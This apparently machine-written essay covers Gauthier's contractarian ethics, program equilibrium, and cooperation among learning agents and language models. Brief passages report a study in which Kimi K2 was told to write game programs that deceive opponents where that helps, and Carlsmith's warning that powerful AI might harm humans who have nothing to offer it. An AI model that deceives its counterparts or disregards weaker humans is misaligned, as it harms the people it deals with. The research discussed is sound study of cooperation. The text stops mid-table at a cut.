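Gauthier imagined an agent choosing between the two dispositions before meeting anyone. Suppose at first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Nobody will cooperate with a straightforward maximiser, so he gets 1/3 from every meeting. A constrained maximiser gets 2/3 from others like her and 1/3 from everyone else. If half the people she meets are like her, she averages 1/2. She does better than him as long as she has any chance of meeting another constrained maximiser.

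### When cooperating pays

Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but still make mistakes.

Call constrained maximisers cooperators and straightforward maximisers defectors. As before, exploiting a partner is worth 1 and being exploited 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u2 and mutual defection u1. Cooperators make up a share r of the population. Two cooperators who meet recognise each other with probability p, and then both cooperate. When a cooperator meets a defector, there is a probability q that she takes him for a cooperator and he exploits her. In all other cases both defect and get u1. The average payoffs are then

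- for a cooperator: u1 + rp(u2 − u1) − (1 − r)qu1
- for a defector: u1 + rq(1 − u1)

A cooperator gains u2 − u1 each time she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses u1 each time a defector exploits her. A defector gains 1 − u1 each time he exploits a cooperator. Being a cooperator pays better if

rp(u2 − u1) > rq(1 − u1) + (1 − r)qu1

and dividing both sides by rq(u2 − u1) gives

p/q > (1 − u1)/(u2 − u1) + (1 − r)u1/(r(u2 − u1)).

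The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting a cooperator with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects what cooperators lose to defectors, and it grows as cooperators become rarer. With u1 = 1/3 and u2 = 2/3, the right-hand side equals 1 + 1/r.

| Share of cooperators (r) | p must be more than |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 times q |
| 1/4 | 5 times q |
| 1/2 | 3 times q |
| 9/10 | about 2.1 times q |

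If half the population cooperates, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, cooperators average 0.45 and defectors 0.40. If defectors get better at passing for cooperators and q rises to 0.4, cooperators average 0.42 and defectors 0.47. These figures illustrate Hobbes's reply to the Foole, who does well only if other people misjudge him often enough.

To meet the condition, cooperators need to get better at telling the two kinds of people apart. They can't meet it just by being more trusting. That would raise p, because they would recognise one another more often, but it would also raise q.

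Gauthier's formula also leaves out the case in which one cooperator recognises another who fails to recognise her, and the second unintentionally exploits the first. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) revises the argument to allow for this. With the payoffs above, the mistake does little harm, because it gives the pair a total of 1, while mutual defection would give them only 2/3.

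### Objections to the choice of disposition

Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument suits a single rational actor who joins a population that simply follows rules. Mintoff makes a similar complaint. When Gauthier's agents decide whether to cooperate, they know that the others are also deciding, but when they choose a disposition, they treat everyone else's as fixed.

The formula shows what happens without this assumption. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, p/q is 4.5, so cooperating is the better choice only if r is above 2/7. Nobody gains by becoming a defector in a population of cooperators, or by becoming a cooperator in a population of defectors, where she would meet no one to cooperate with and some of the others would exploit her. Both populations are stable, so the agents face much the same coordination problem as Whiff and Poof. Gauthier has shown that a society of cooperators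 can sustain itself, which is an important result, but not that a society of Fooles has any reason to change one member at a time.

Mintoff also finds a gap in Gauthier's account of how cooperators recognise each other. Suppose each of two people will cooperate if and only if she expects the other to, and both know this. It doesn't follow that either will expect cooperation, so each may wait for the other forever. Gauthier could say instead that a constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximiser, but then the definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for some further trait, such as being ready to return cooperation after seeing the other person cooperate. People can recognise this trait without knowing what a constrained maximiser is. Computer programs that read each other's code have the same circularity problem.

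Gauthier also compared only two dispositions, and there may be better ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a constrained maximiser cooperates even with people who would cooperate whatever she did. An agent who exploited these people but cooperated with constrained maximisers would get a higher payoff, if the constrained maximisers didn't hold the exploitation against her. Mintoff accepts that constrained maximisation isn't the best disposition in realistic conditions, but he thinks the best one will still sometimes pass up the highest payoff, which would be enough to answer the Foole.

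Even if a disposition is worth acquiring, an agent may have no reason to act on it. Carlsmith imagines an eccentric, Ed, who offers ten million dollars to anyone who presses a button. For the next four hours, the button makes the presser disposed to tear out a handful of hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" Pressing it is obviously sensible, but once the presser is home with the money and a roommate shouts "Eureka!", tearing out hair achieves nothing. The Foole could say the same about keeping a promise after his partner has kept hers. Gauthier can reply that Ed pays people to press the button and doesn't care what they do later, while cooperators look for people who will really keep their word. This is a good reply as long as cooperators can detect who will.

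According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier changed his account in 2013 to describe the parties as "Pareto-optimizers" instead of constrained maximisers. Pareto-optimizers take any gain they can have at nobody's expense. He presented the change as a different idea of rational action, not as an extra motive. It avoids the awkward step from dispositions to actions, but the Foole can now ask why he should accept the new idea of rationality.

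### Which plan, and from what starting point?

Constrained maximisers also have to choose a joint plan. In another of Carlsmith's examples, two people, here called Ann and Ben, each have a "give" button and a "take" button. Pressing "take" gives the presser one happy day. If Ann gives, Ben gets two days, and if Ben gives, Ann gets three. If both take, each gets one day, and if both give, Ann gets three and Ben gets two.

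Under Gauthier's rule of equal proportional gains, Ann always gives and Ben takes one time in nine. Ann then averages 8/3 days and Ben 19/9. If both always gave, Ann would get 80% of her largest possible gain and Ben only 60% of his. Under Nash's rule, both would always give. Two constrained maximisers could therefore disagree about which plan is fair. The difference is small here, and Gauthier asks only that a plan come close to the fair one, but the difference was much larger for Braithwaite's musicians.

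The result also depends on the disagreement point. Gauthier didn't want people to improve their terms by harming others first, so he adopted a proviso that he traced to John Locke. It forbids bettering one's own position by worsening another person's, except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. The other person's position is worsened if they are worse off than they would have been had the two never interacted.

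Carlsmith illustrates the proviso with two people on an island. If one pushes the other into a pond, he makes her worse off than she would have been without him. If he walks past when she is already drowning, he doesn't make her worse off, because she would also have drowned if he weren't there. Both may grab as much fruit as they can, since each would have had all of it if alone. But neither may take vegetables the other has grown unless he or she compensates the grower, because without the grower there would be no garden. The proviso would also rule out the kind of threat advantage that helped Matthew.

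Gauthier gave two reasons why rational agents wouldn't make threats. The first is that carrying out a threat harms the person who made it, so he won't do it. Carlsmith finds this strange in a theory where agents can bind themselves to keep promises against their interests, since they could presumably bind themselves to carry out threats against their interests too. He prefers the second reason, which is that threats tend to leave both sides worse off, so agents would do well to give them up if others do the same.

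But the proviso forbids not only threats but also theft and coercion that benefit the perpetrator directly. Gauthier again appeals to self-interest, arguing that people who have been robbed or beaten into a bad position won't willingly keep an agreement that starts from there, so a stable agreement needs a starting point free of coercion.

Another of Carlsmith's examples, adapted from Gauthier, challenges this. A strong man, Big, beats a weaker one, Little, to make him grow a garden. Big then notices that both of them would do better if he stopped the beatings and Little worked willingly. Gauthier thinks that Little should refuse and hold out for the terms he would have got if Big had never beaten him. Refusing makes sense if Big needs Little's willing work badly enough, or if Big would never have started the beatings had he expected Little to refuse. Otherwise, it only leads to more beatings.

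So the proviso is good advice for people of roughly equal strength. When one side is much stronger, it protects the weaker only if the stronger accepts it for a moral reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general problem for contract theories based on self-interest. If the parties need moral rules before they bargain, the agreement can't be the source of all morality. Without such rules, the division they agree on may simply reflect their threats. Still, the premise Gauthier needs is fairly modest, because Ann and Ben could both accept the proviso and disagree about almost everything else that makes a life or a society good.

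### An agreement nobody made

Gauthier's agents should follow the terms they would have agreed to in a bargain that never took place. Carlsmith doubts that this can follow from self-interest, because people would have made countless agreements in different situations. Anyone would have agreed to tear out some hair on hearing "Eureka!" if Ed had offered enough money, but that doesn't give people who never met Ed a reason to do it. Gauthier has to explain why his hypothetical bargain is different.

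Gauthier answered in 2013 that a real bargain among everyone is impossible, and that following the terms people would probably have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith sees the appeal but replies that an egoist needn't care whether society is voluntary. Gauthier's defenders can also say that the bargain was never meant to bind anyone as a promise does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a thought experiment to find out what practical reason requires of people who can gain from one another. This avoids the objection that an imaginary contract is no contract, but the egoist can still ask why reason requires these terms rather than others.

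A more practical reply seems better. Carlsmith accepts that agents who recognise each other can avoid negotiating, policing and fighting by going straight to the terms they would have reached anyway. The imagined bargain then works like any other convention, and an agent has reason to follow it because others do. But this gives the agent no reason to follow it among people who use a different convention or none.

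Carlsmith also objects that the theory gives people the wrong reasons to behave well. He imagines an egoist who beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's account, the egoist has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, a bit like saving too little for retirement. The man's suffering matters only because it would have affected the terms of the bargain. Carlsmith once thought this objection nearly decisive, but now gives it less weight. Someone who thinks all reasons depend on what a person cares about will find it hard to give an egoist any better reason to behave well, and Gauthier at least tries to offer one. Gauthier also expected people who cooperate successfully to grow fond of each other, as members of an orchestra might, and then to treat each other well for its own sake.

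This is an objection to calling the result morality, and people can still cooperate without admirable motives. But Hampton also thought that people who valued one another only for the benefits would be unlikely to keep their agreements without some natural inclination to be moral. If she was right, the objection applies to the cooperation itself as well.

### Those with nothing to offer

Carlsmith's last objection is that the theory protects people only as far as they are useful. In his example, Big and Little can each create one happy day for himself or two for the other, so each gets two days if both give. But Big can get three days by burning Little alive, so a selfish Big burns him. The proviso doesn't help, because it applies only between people who intend to cooperate. If Little had less to offer, Big would burn him for a smaller gain, and if Little had nothing to offer, his interests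 wouldn't count at all.

A skilled liar also does better as a defector if he deals mostly with trusting people who are easy to fool, because q is then high. Carlsmith observes that the liar then has fewer duties because he lies well, and the people he cheats have less protection because they are bad at spotting lies.

Hume's example of powerless creatures already raised this problem for justice based on mutual usefulness, and critics have applied it to severely disabled people, animals and future generations. Eva Kittay, a philosopher who writes on care, adds that a contract among independent people will tend to underrate the needs of those who look after the people it excludes.

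Carole Pateman argued that men have in effect made a contract with each other to dominate women, and Charles Mills argued that white people have done the same to dominate non-white people. A defender of Gauthier can answer that women and non-white people are able to give and return benefits, so excluding them is irrational. Gauthier also thought his theory helped to expose exploitation within families, where affection can lead people to accept arrangements they would otherwise reject. This is one reason to leave concern for others out of the bargain, because whoever cares more could end up with worse terms.

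The philosopher Lawrence Becker made a similar case for disabled people. Most can contribute, or could with some help, so everyone gains by including them. For those who can't, he proposed insurance that guarantees care to anyone who needs it. But people who know they are healthy will want to pay lower premiums than people at greater risk, and asking everyone to pay the same, as if they didn't know their own condition, brings back something like Rawls's veil of ignorance. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis pointed out that people who depend on others can also contribute trust, which makes agreements easier for everyone to enforce.

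Andrew Cohen tried to include animals indirectly. Suppose that Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If she agrees and later hurts Rosko, she wrongs both him and Bob. But Rosko's protection depends on Bob caring about him and having something that Jane wants, so a stray dog with no one to bargain for it would be unprotected.

These replies cover many more people than critics sometimes allow, but they don't cover anyone who has nothing to offer and no ally who does. Some philosophers treat concern for such outsiders as a separate part of morality. Gauthier can't, because he wanted to derive all of morality from agreement. Carlsmith suggests calling what Gauthier found "cooperation" and keeping "morality" for something wider. He adds that advanced AI systems may one day be to humans as Big is to Little, and he warns against assuming that they will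 be kind just because they are clever enough to see the benefits of cooperating.

### Moehler's minimal morality

The philosopher Michael Moehler tried to save part of Gauthier's project by making it less ambitious. He thought that constrained maximisation built morality into the idea of reason, so he began with the ordinary theory of rational choice. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens 2020) describes the theory in his book *Minimal Morality* (2018) as having two levels. People who share moral ideals can use them, and they rely on self-interest only where moral disagreement is deep, nobody will accept an arbitrator and the parties are ready to fight.

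For these conflicts, Moehler defends the Weak Principle of Universalization. Each party may pursue its interests only if its opponents get a minimum standard of living, as far as the disputed goods allow, and can gain more according to their bargaining power. In practice, this is the Nash bargaining solution with a safety net. Moehler argues that this principle is the only rational choice for agents who prefer almost any peace to violence. He thinks people left without enough to live on would fight for it, so the stronger side has a selfish reason to provide the minimum.

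Messina and Wiens built a formal model of this argument and found that it works only if the parties have very few options. In Moehler's version, they can follow his principle, give everything to one side, or give everything to the other. Once they can also consider fixed divisions, such as three eighths to one and five eighths to the other, the folk theorem applies, and any fixed division that gives both more than they would get by fighting is an equilibrium. To exclude these divisions, Moehler has to say that rational people insist on shares that reflect their bargaining power, but the standard theory of rationality requires only that each party do its best given what it expects the other to do.

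They also show that the safety net doesn't follow from self-interest. Suppose two parties have 100 units to divide, and each needs 20 to live. If they fight, the stronger gets 30 and the weaker 10. Nash's rule gives them 60 and 40. Moehler's principle first moves 10 units from the stronger party's starting point to the weaker's, so both start at 20 and each ends up with 50. But the weaker party already gets twice what it needs under Nash's rule and has no reason to fight, so the stronger has no selfish reason to give up 10 units.

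Suppose that a fight would leave the stronger party with 70 and the weaker with nothing. Nash's rule gives them 85 and 15, which is less than the weaker needs. Moehler's principle would give them 65 and 35, so the stronger party would rather fight and get 70. In their model, the stronger party's gain from accepting Moehler's principle instead of fighting always equals the weaker party's share under Nash's rule minus the minimum it needs, so the gain is negative whenever Nash's rule leaves the weaker party short.

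Moehler might reply that a well-fed opponent becomes a more productive partner, so a concession now leaves both sides more to divide later. Messina and Wiens answer that he would have to add this as an assumption, and that a larger or smaller concession than the one he proposes might work just as well. The stronger party could still accept the safety net because it thinks nobody should have to bargain while hungry. That is a moral premise, though two parties who agree on it could disagree about religion, politics and most of ethics.

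## Computer programs that read each other's code

Gauthier's cooperators sometimes misjudge other people's dispositions. Computer programs could avoid this problem by reading each other's complete code before acting. In a program game, two players each write a program, and each program receives the other's code and then outputs a move. This is the purest form of the conditional view, because each player submits only a conditional strategy, which the other program can check without information about the player's values.

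Shops already publish conditional strategies of this kind when they promise to match any competitor's price. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, presumably because nobody can win customers by undercutting. The sellers' cooperation then leaves customers paying higher prices.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

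In 1988, J. V. Howard introduced the idea of programs that read each other's code, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz later developed it formally, according to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013). Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two programmers who must each decide whether to open some disk space to public use. Their choice is a prisoner's dilemma in which opening the space counts as cooperating. Tennenholtz suggests that both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

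A program can base its move on another program's code because, as John von Neumann pointed out in his early work on computers, a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so each player gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium.

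This removes the advantage shared values seemed to have when agents meet only once. If Yudkowsky's humans and paperclip maximizer both submitted Tennenholtz's program, and each could be sure the code it saw was the code that would run, they would cooperate even if they never met again.

But the program compares text rather than behaviour, so a single extra space makes it defect. Two programmers who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write it differently and get 1 each. They need to agree on the exact wording beforehand, which is hard for strangers to do. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the arrangement fragile and doubts that it would occur in practice.

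### Running the other program

Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, proposed a program that responds to behaviour instead. It uses a small probability ε, set here at 0.05, and works as follows:

1. With probability 0.05, cooperate and stop.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one.
3. Make whatever move the simulated program makes.

Suppose both players submit this program. The first program usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At each level there is a 5% chance that the program cooperates without simulating anything. Eventually one does, and each level above it copies that move, up to the real game. Two copies therefore always cooperate and get 3 each. The chain is 1/0.05 = 20 runs long on average, counting the first, and fewer than one in a hundred chains goes beyond 100 runs.

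A program that always defects does badly against this one. It meets cooperation 5% of the time and defection 95% of the time, so it averages

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2

instead of the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Occasional cheating doesn't pay either. A program that defects at random one time in ten averages about 2.9, because Oesterheld's program copies its defections almost as often as it makes them. Oesterheld's program averages 0.95 against a constant defector, only slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting too.

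A larger ε shortens the chain but makes defection more rewarding. With these payoffs, ε can be as high as 1/3, which cuts the average chain to three runs. Above that, a player would gain by defecting now and then.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program, the simulation takes the place of the previous round. He also showed how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for games played only once, which can give players some of the benefits of a long relationship.

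The program can take a long time to run, a problem mentioned in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that gives the program in a few lines of code. The problem is much worse with three players, because each program has to simulate two others. With ε at 0.05, each run then starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call this a "hydra of simulations" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, the program also cooperates with opponents that would cooperate whatever it did, so it misses the payoff of 5 it could get by defecting.

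### Proving what the other program will do

A program can also reason about the other's code without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) describes programs that act on what they can prove about each other. The simplest, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it.

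Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This condition seems to leave both waiting, much as Gauthier's cooperators might wait for each other, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb solves the problem. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. This follows from their code, so the proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true." According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove P itself. Both programs therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

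Real computers can't search through proofs of every length. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which stops searching at a fixed proof length. They showed that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. They also found that some designs that look likely to defect against each other cooperate, and they listed ten open problems. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved one of these problems and checked their results with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. Some of the outcomes still depend on an open question about how long certain proofs are.

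Unlike exact matching, this method doesn't require the players to write the same program. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) pairs a program that simulates its opponent with one that searches for proofs. If there is a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, the proving program cooperates, and the simulating program then cooperates too, either by chance or by copying its opponent. By Löb's theorem, this proof exists. Two strangers who dislike being cheated could therefore write different kinds of programs and still cooperate.

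Proofs about ordinary software are much harder to find. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no general method can verify the behaviour of every possible program. Practical results have also been poor. Glass (2026) describes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

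### The folk theorem for program games

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. Any outcome that the players' strategies can produce is the result of some program equilibrium, provided it gives each player at least what that player can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. The proof extends the exact-match program to include a plan for all the players and a punishment for each of them. If all the texts match, every program carries out its part of the plan. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs hold that player to its guaranteed minimum.

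In a repeated game, Row could defect in every second round while Column always cooperated, but only if the players were patient enough. In a program game, Row's program can toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate while Column's always cooperates, so that Row expects 4 and Column 1.5. This is stable even if the players meet only once, so it requires no patience. Cooper and colleagues found that programs based on simulation can also reach this wide range of outcomes if they all share the same random numbers, but only some of it if they don't.

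Visible code therefore removes the fear of cheating but does not determine the terms of cooperation. Suppose that two players, Row and Column, each choose between two programs that search for proofs.

- Row's equal program cooperates if it can prove that Column's will, and otherwise defects.
- Row's greedy program tosses a coin between cooperating and defecting if it can prove that Column's will cooperate, and otherwise defects.
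- Column's firm program cooperates only if it can prove that Row's is certain to cooperate.
- Column's flexible program cooperates if it can prove that Row's will do so with at least even odds.

| | Column submits firm program | Column submits flexible program |
|---|---|---|
| Row submits equal program | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Row submits greedy program | 1, 1 | 4, 1.5 |

When the greedy program meets the firm one, both defect. The greedy program is never certain to cooperate, so the firm program can't find the proof it needs and defects. The greedy program then can't find its proof either. Each player gets 1, which is less than they would have got under either set of terms, even though both programs read each other's code perfectly and neither was written to cheat.

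Two of the pairs are equilibria. If Column is firm, Row does best with the equal program, and if Row is greedy, Column does best with the flexible one. Row prefers the second equilibrium and Column the first, so this is a bargaining problem like the one about the concert, except that the players are now choosing programs. Each wants to commit to a demand and make the other adapt, and visible code makes this easier. A program will carry out any threat its author writes into it, and the other side can read the threat in advance. This includes threats that hurt the player making them, which Gauthier thought rational agents wouldn't carry out.

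The players could talk before submitting their programs and adopt one of the rules proposed for Braithwaite's musicians. The programs would then enforce that rule, but two people who couldn't agree on how to divide the evenings would have just as much trouble agreeing on which programs to write.

### Agents that know only how alike they are

Agents rarely have complete access to each other's code, and a neural network can't easily take another network of the same size as input. Full access also leaves many equilibria to choose from. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) designed a game to avoid these problems. Each agent receives only a number that measures how much the two agents' policies, or rules for choosing moves, differ.

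In the simplest example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference between the agents is no larger than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the reported difference is never above 1, so both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent cooperates 80% of the time, but the gap of 0.1 makes the other agent cooperate only 90% of the time. In this version of the game, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 when the other defects, whatever else happens. The player therefore gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

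Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and so is constant defection by both. In all of these equilibria the two agents cooperate equally often, which rules out outcomes such as the 4 and 1.5 above. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any Pareto-optimal equilibrium must give both players the same payoff. The players' positions must be interchangeable, the effects of their moves must add up, and the measure of difference must be reasonable, for example by never rating a copy as more different than some other policy. The proof relies on the fact that a player with the lower payoff could submit a copy of the other's policy.

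This is the nearest that programs come to settling the terms without a principle of fairness, but the terms depend heavily on how difference is measured. The same researchers proved in another folk theorem that a suitable measure can support any outcome that gives both players more than their guaranteed minimum, so whoever picks the measure can also pick the terms. For example, one measure supports an equilibrium in which one agent always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. The equal-payoff theorem also doesn't apply to Luke and Matthew, because their positions aren't interchangeable.

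The researchers then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They built a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which each network produces a mathematical function. The closer this function is to a target function, the more cooperative the network's move is. Full cooperation gives both players −1 and full defection gives both −5. The networks took turns adjusting their policies to do as well as possible against each other.

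In 26 runs that started from random policies, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught the networks to cooperate with similar opponents and to defect more against different ones. When the pretrained networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff across all 28 runs was −2.77, which means the networks achieved a little over half of the possible gain from cooperating. The two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average.

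Each network pursued only its own payoff, so the result supports the view that agents can cooperate without a common aim. But both networks had the same pretraining, and without it they didn't learn to cooperate. Their cooperation also weakened once they began adjusting to each other. The researchers warn that practice against copies of itself and random networks may not prepare an agent for a skilled opponent that isn't a copy.

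Duclaux and colleagues studied other kinds of partial knowledge. In their model, each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing. More accurate information increased both how much cooperation could be stable and how much emerged when successful programs became more common.

### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can read unfamiliar code and estimate what it will do without having to find a proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly written by people. A model had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. In a harder version, the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

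| Model | Correct on original code | Correct with names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 73.9% |

o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length, answered directly, while the other models were prompted to reason step by step first. Scores changed little when the names were removed, so the models were probably following the logic of the code and not just recognising famous strategies. Newer models may well do better, but the test is easier than a real player's task of predicting how a program will treat an opponent that responds to it.

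Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 write programs that played each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, the model could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers gave it one of three goals: to get the highest payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception where that would help. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and a game in which they moved around a grid collecting coins. In the coin game, a player gained 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and lost 2 when the opponent took one.

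All three kinds of player generally did best when paired with the cooperative kind. The other two exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive players didn't do much better than their opponents. The researchers then used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds would spread in a large population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive players were both stable. In the coin game, the players told only to get the highest payoff took over from every starting mix.

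These results are weaker evidence about visible code than the set-up suggests. The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which would work just as well without visible code.

Lin and colleagues gave o4-mini an easier task, in which the players had the same interests. The model read one player's program, wrote the best reply it could, and revised it after seeing the results. In one game, each player had three moves. The best pair of moves gave both players 11, but if only one of them chose the right move, they could both lose 30. The programs settled on the best pair almost immediately, and did equally well in two similar games. They were much less reliable in a grid game where two players had to collect food together. The first three games resemble that of Whiff and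 Poof, who agreed on the value of every outcome but not on what to expect from each other. A player can learn what to expect by reading the other's program, but not from their shared values alone.

Glass replaced code with plain language. In his game, the first player receives 60 units and either shares them equally with the second or takes them all. Each player's strategy is a short text that everyone can read. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, reads both texts and determines what the first player's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played in both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself. Glass assumed that each additional unit is worth less to a player than the one before, so sharing produces more total value than taking. Five of the nine strategies show the pattern.

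| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with anyone who would share with you | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative strategies, but not with those that share unconditionally | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. So the models read the texts consistently, but the texts didn't settle every decision. When two Mirrors meet, their rule allows them either to both share or to both take, and the model chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the model, not the strategies. If each player relied on its own interpreter, the players couldn't be sure that both interpreters would make the same choice.

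Conditional strategies that enforce different norms can fail to cooperate even when both are willing to and each can read exactly what the other requires. The coalition and Chivalry differ in how they treat a third party, Generous. The coalition takes from Generous because unconditional sharing rewards exploiters. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so it takes from the coalition, and the coalition takes from it too. Each scores 4.11 from their two meetings instead of the 6.87 it would get if both shared.

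Glass then simulated populations in which strategies with higher scores became more common. From 2,000 random starting mixes, about 80% ended with the coalition established and Generous almost extinct. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected Generous from extinction, and the coalition almost disappeared. Both results are stable, and the starting shares of the two rival norms alone predicted the winner in 91% of cases.

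## Learning agents trained on different ideas of fairness

The coalition and Chivalry took from each other because they enforced different norms. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies the same kind of clash between agents that learn how to behave. It considers two companies that each train an AI system to negotiate for them and release it without consulting the other. The talks can fail even if neither company is greedy, because the two may have different ideas of a fair deal.

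### A concert with unequal payoffs

The main example is the concert game with new payoffs. Row prefers Bach and Column prefers Stravinsky.

| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players only have to pick the same concert, and neither can gain by cheating because both get nothing if their choices differ. But three common welfare functions lead to three different ways of coordinating, one of which requires a coin flip that both players can see.

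| Welfare function | Always Bach (4, 1) | Always Stravinsky (2, 2) | Coin toss (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Payoff of the worst-off | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Product of payoffs | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

A fair coin toss maximizes the product of the players' average payoffs. If the players go to Bach with probability p, Row averages 2 + 2p and Column averages 2 − p. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest at p = 1/2. Gauthier's rule of equal proportional gains picks the same coin toss, because it gives each player three quarters of the most they could get. Row gets 3 out of a possible 4, and Column gets 1.5 out of a possible 2.

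Suppose Row's company trains its agent to maximise the sum and Column's company trains its agent to help the worst-off. Row always picks Bach, Column always picks Stravinsky, and both get 0 in every round. Here each company has chosen the principle that favours its own agent. If the companies swapped principles, each agent would insist on the concert it likes less, Stravinsky for Row and Bach for Column, and both would still get 0.

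Impartial welfare functions rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a game whose two equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). The column player prefers the second, but no impartial welfare function ranks it higher. Such a function gives (1, 11) the same score as (11, 1), and both players do better under (15, 10) than under (11, 1). In a symmetric concert game that pays (3, 2) or (2, 3), a fair coin toss is acceptable under every impartial function. Serious normative disagreement requires some asymmetry between the players.

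It also needs a way to compare their payoffs. If Column's company measured its payoffs in units half as large, the payoffs for the two concerts would be (4, 2) and (2, 4). The game would then be symmetric, and a coin toss would again be the obvious answer. The sum and the worst-off rule give different answers in the original table only because they count one point for Row as equal to one point for Column, a step that also caused trouble in Braithwaite's example of the musicians.

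Asymmetries like this are common. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of two agents dividing a pie. One values every slice equally, while the other is risk-averse and gets value equal to the square root of its share. The first agent gets 2/3 of the pie under Nash's rule, about 62% under equal proportional gains, and 3/4 under a rule that maximises the sum of the two agents' values.

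### Four games and two learning methods

The researchers used four games in order to separate the temptation to cheat from disagreement about fairness.

| Game | Can an agent gain by cheating? | Are there rival fair outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
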